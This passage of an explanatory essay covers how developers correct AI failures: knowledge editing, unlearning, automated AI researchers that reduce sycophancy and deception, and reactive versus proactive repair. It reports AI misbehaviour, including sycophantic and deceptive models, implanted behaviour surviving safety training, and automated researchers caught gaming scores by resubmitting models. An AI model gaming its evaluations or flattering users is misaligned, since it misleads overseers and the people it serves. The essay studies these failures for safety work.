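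Suppose a developer fine-tunes a sycophantic model on conversations where a user insists on a wrong answer to a maths problem and the assistant politely disagrees. The model could learn to disagree whenever a user is wrong, or only when the subject is maths. Both rules fit every example, and a test with new maths problems would not distinguish them. If the model was sycophantic in 40% of conversations, whatever the subject, and maths makes up 10% of use, the narrow rule would lower the overall rate only to 36%, even though the test found no remaining sycophancy.

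Small technical choices can determine which of these solutions an edit produces. Ye and colleagues lowered MEMIT's learning rate, which sets the size of each update step, from 0.5 to 0.01. This reduced unwanted side effects more than a rival method did with its three sets of constraints designed for that purpose.

One way to correct a model is to train it on the consequences of a new fact as well as the fact itself. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* describes a method that trains a model on stories about each new fact and on questions that require reasoning from it. On one dataset, Qwen3 then answered 97.1% of reworded questions and 95.6% of unfamiliar reasoning questions correctly, and scored 95.4% on unrelated facts. On a second dataset, the figures were 96.7%, 82.8% and 87.1%. The model showed no loss on a broad test of knowledge. These results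 are much better than those of most editing methods, but somebody has to generate suitable stories and questions for every correction.

### Removing knowledge instead of replacing it

Developers use unlearning to remove some knowledge or ability from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon. The most thorough method is to retrain the model without the data it learned this from. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text. Knowledge in a network can be harder to remove than an agent's stored note, which a developer can find and delete, because the knowledge may be spread over many weights and reachable through many different questions.

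After a repair, a developer has to test rephrased versions of the original question as well as the question itself, because the model may still give the same information when someone asks in another language or asks for each step separately. The developer also has to check that the model has kept related knowledge. For example, a model repaired so that it no longer describes a nerve agent would pass any test for that description even if it had lost all its knowledge of chemistry.

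Writing the denial of a false belief into a model's weights can fail to remove the belief. Liu and colleagues edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asked what her mother language was. After such edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B gave the denied answer 83% of the time. The edit had strengthened the link between the name and "English", and the word "not" made little difference.

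### Automated researchers that repaired ten failures

Researchers found in 2024 that behaviour they had implanted in language models could survive safety training. Later work on failures that nobody had implanted has been more encouraging. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes other models to correct safety failures, and reports that the agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals).

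The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to act as a researcher and reduce ten failures in small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, social bias and claims that a source did not support. Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and used the score to choose the next attempt. They were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

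Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 90%, for example, has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven, so a method that works on only one style of question scores badly. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives about 43%, where an ordinary average would give 63%. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the total is zero.

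Chen and colleagues also tested whether the repairs worked beyond these benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods also helped in almost all tests with Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Petri is a more independent test than the unseen benchmark, which Chen and colleagues used to select those methods.

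This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can correct more than the reported cases. It also fits the argument about corrected examples. When the automated researchers worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The different framings in the full set ruled out many of the narrow rules.

These repairs reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception. For sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in another. Each method also had to pass tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but it failed only if its score dropped by a statistically clear amount. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure, and they did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

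The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one for each failure. For deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap. But the researchers could not see a score and try again, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

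Another trial used a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its data.

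The study's main limitation is that people specified every failure in advance. Each automated researcher received a definition of the failure, a list of benchmarks and the model's starting scores. The study therefore supports optimism about repairing errors that a developer can define and measure, but not errors that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark, an automated researcher has nothing to improve. In GPT-4o's case, OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk but had no release test for it, and began adding one only after the rollback.

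An automated repair also needs checking. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the monitor can count only the cheating it detects, and the model that did the research also confirmed each case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, even without cheating, developers could become confident in a failed repair if people and AI systems overlook the same systematic errors in research that is hard to judge.

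### Patching cases or correcting the whole condition

The automated researchers aimed at a whole type of behaviour from the start. Developers who respond to complaints usually fix one case at a time. In *Position*, a paper from NVIDIA, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this reactive correction and propose a proactive alternative. The developer starts from written requirements, such as a driving handbook, and breaks them down into conditions the system must handle. When an error is reported, the developer works on every condition it involves. If a self-driving car fails to stop for a parked fire engine, the developer would work on how the car responds to all stationary public-service vehicles, including school buses.

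Chang and colleagues compare the approaches with a simple model. A system has M faulty scenarios, which fall into K equal groups. In each round, one scenario comes up at random. A reactive developer fixes it with probability p_R, while a proactive developer fixes its whole group with probability p_P. The expected numbers of rounds until everything works are

reactive: (M / p_R) · H_M

proactive: (K / p_P) · H_K

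where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The reason is that when s faults remain, a round finds one of them with probability s/M and fixes it with probability p_R, so the next repair takes M/(s·p_R) rounds on average. Adding these up from s = M down to s = 1 gives the reactive formula, and the same reasoning for groups gives the proactive one.

Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios in 100 groups, and that a fix for one scenario works half the time and a fix for a whole group works a quarter of the time. The reactive developer needs about 15,000 rounds and the proactive one about 2,100. The reactive developer uses nearly 40% of its rounds on the last ten scenarios, because these rarely come up. Its list of known but unfixed faults also grows longer, peaking at about 250, compared with fewer than 100 for the proactive developer. The proactive approach would still be faster in this example if group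 fixes worked only 4% of the time.

These figures rest on the generous assumptions that every scenario is equally likely, that a successful group fix repairs all ten scenarios at once, and that no repair undoes an earlier one. The editing results give reason to doubt the last two. The developer's groups also have to match the way the system generalises. If a person groups fire engines with school buses by purpose, but the network groups vehicles by colour or shape, training on fire engines may do little for buses.

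Chang and colleagues do not test their proposal on a real system, and their main example is weak evidence. They infer that the developer of a self-driving system patched its handling of fire engines after a fatal crash in 2023, because they know of no later reports of such crashes. They then describe a 2025 crash involving a parked school bus, but the article they cite is about a test with child-sized dummies.

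They accept that reactive correction is better for urgent faults, and may be enough when there are few possible errors or the errors have little in common. The approaches can also be combined. OpenAI's new system prompt and rollback dealt with the immediate problem, and a sycophancy test can help prevent similar faults in later updates. Waiting for each case to appear is least acceptable when the error could be catastrophic, because each case must cause harm before anyone repairs it.

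### Copies and consequences beyond the developer's reach

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the model ran on computers it controlled. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Marketing AI Institute quotes Roetzer, who pointed out after the rollback that nobody can withdraw an open model this way. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and filters on the developer's servers do not protect people who run the model elsewhere. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses and old copies still handle 10 million uses a month, we should expect about 100 failures a month from those copies, however good the correction is.

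Even a repair that reaches every copy changes only what the model does next. It doesn't reverse an impulsive decision that a user has already made on a sycophantic model's advice. To remedy such harm, the developer first has to find out who was affected, which requires records of what the faulty version did. If someone discovers the fault only after two years, those records may no longer exist.
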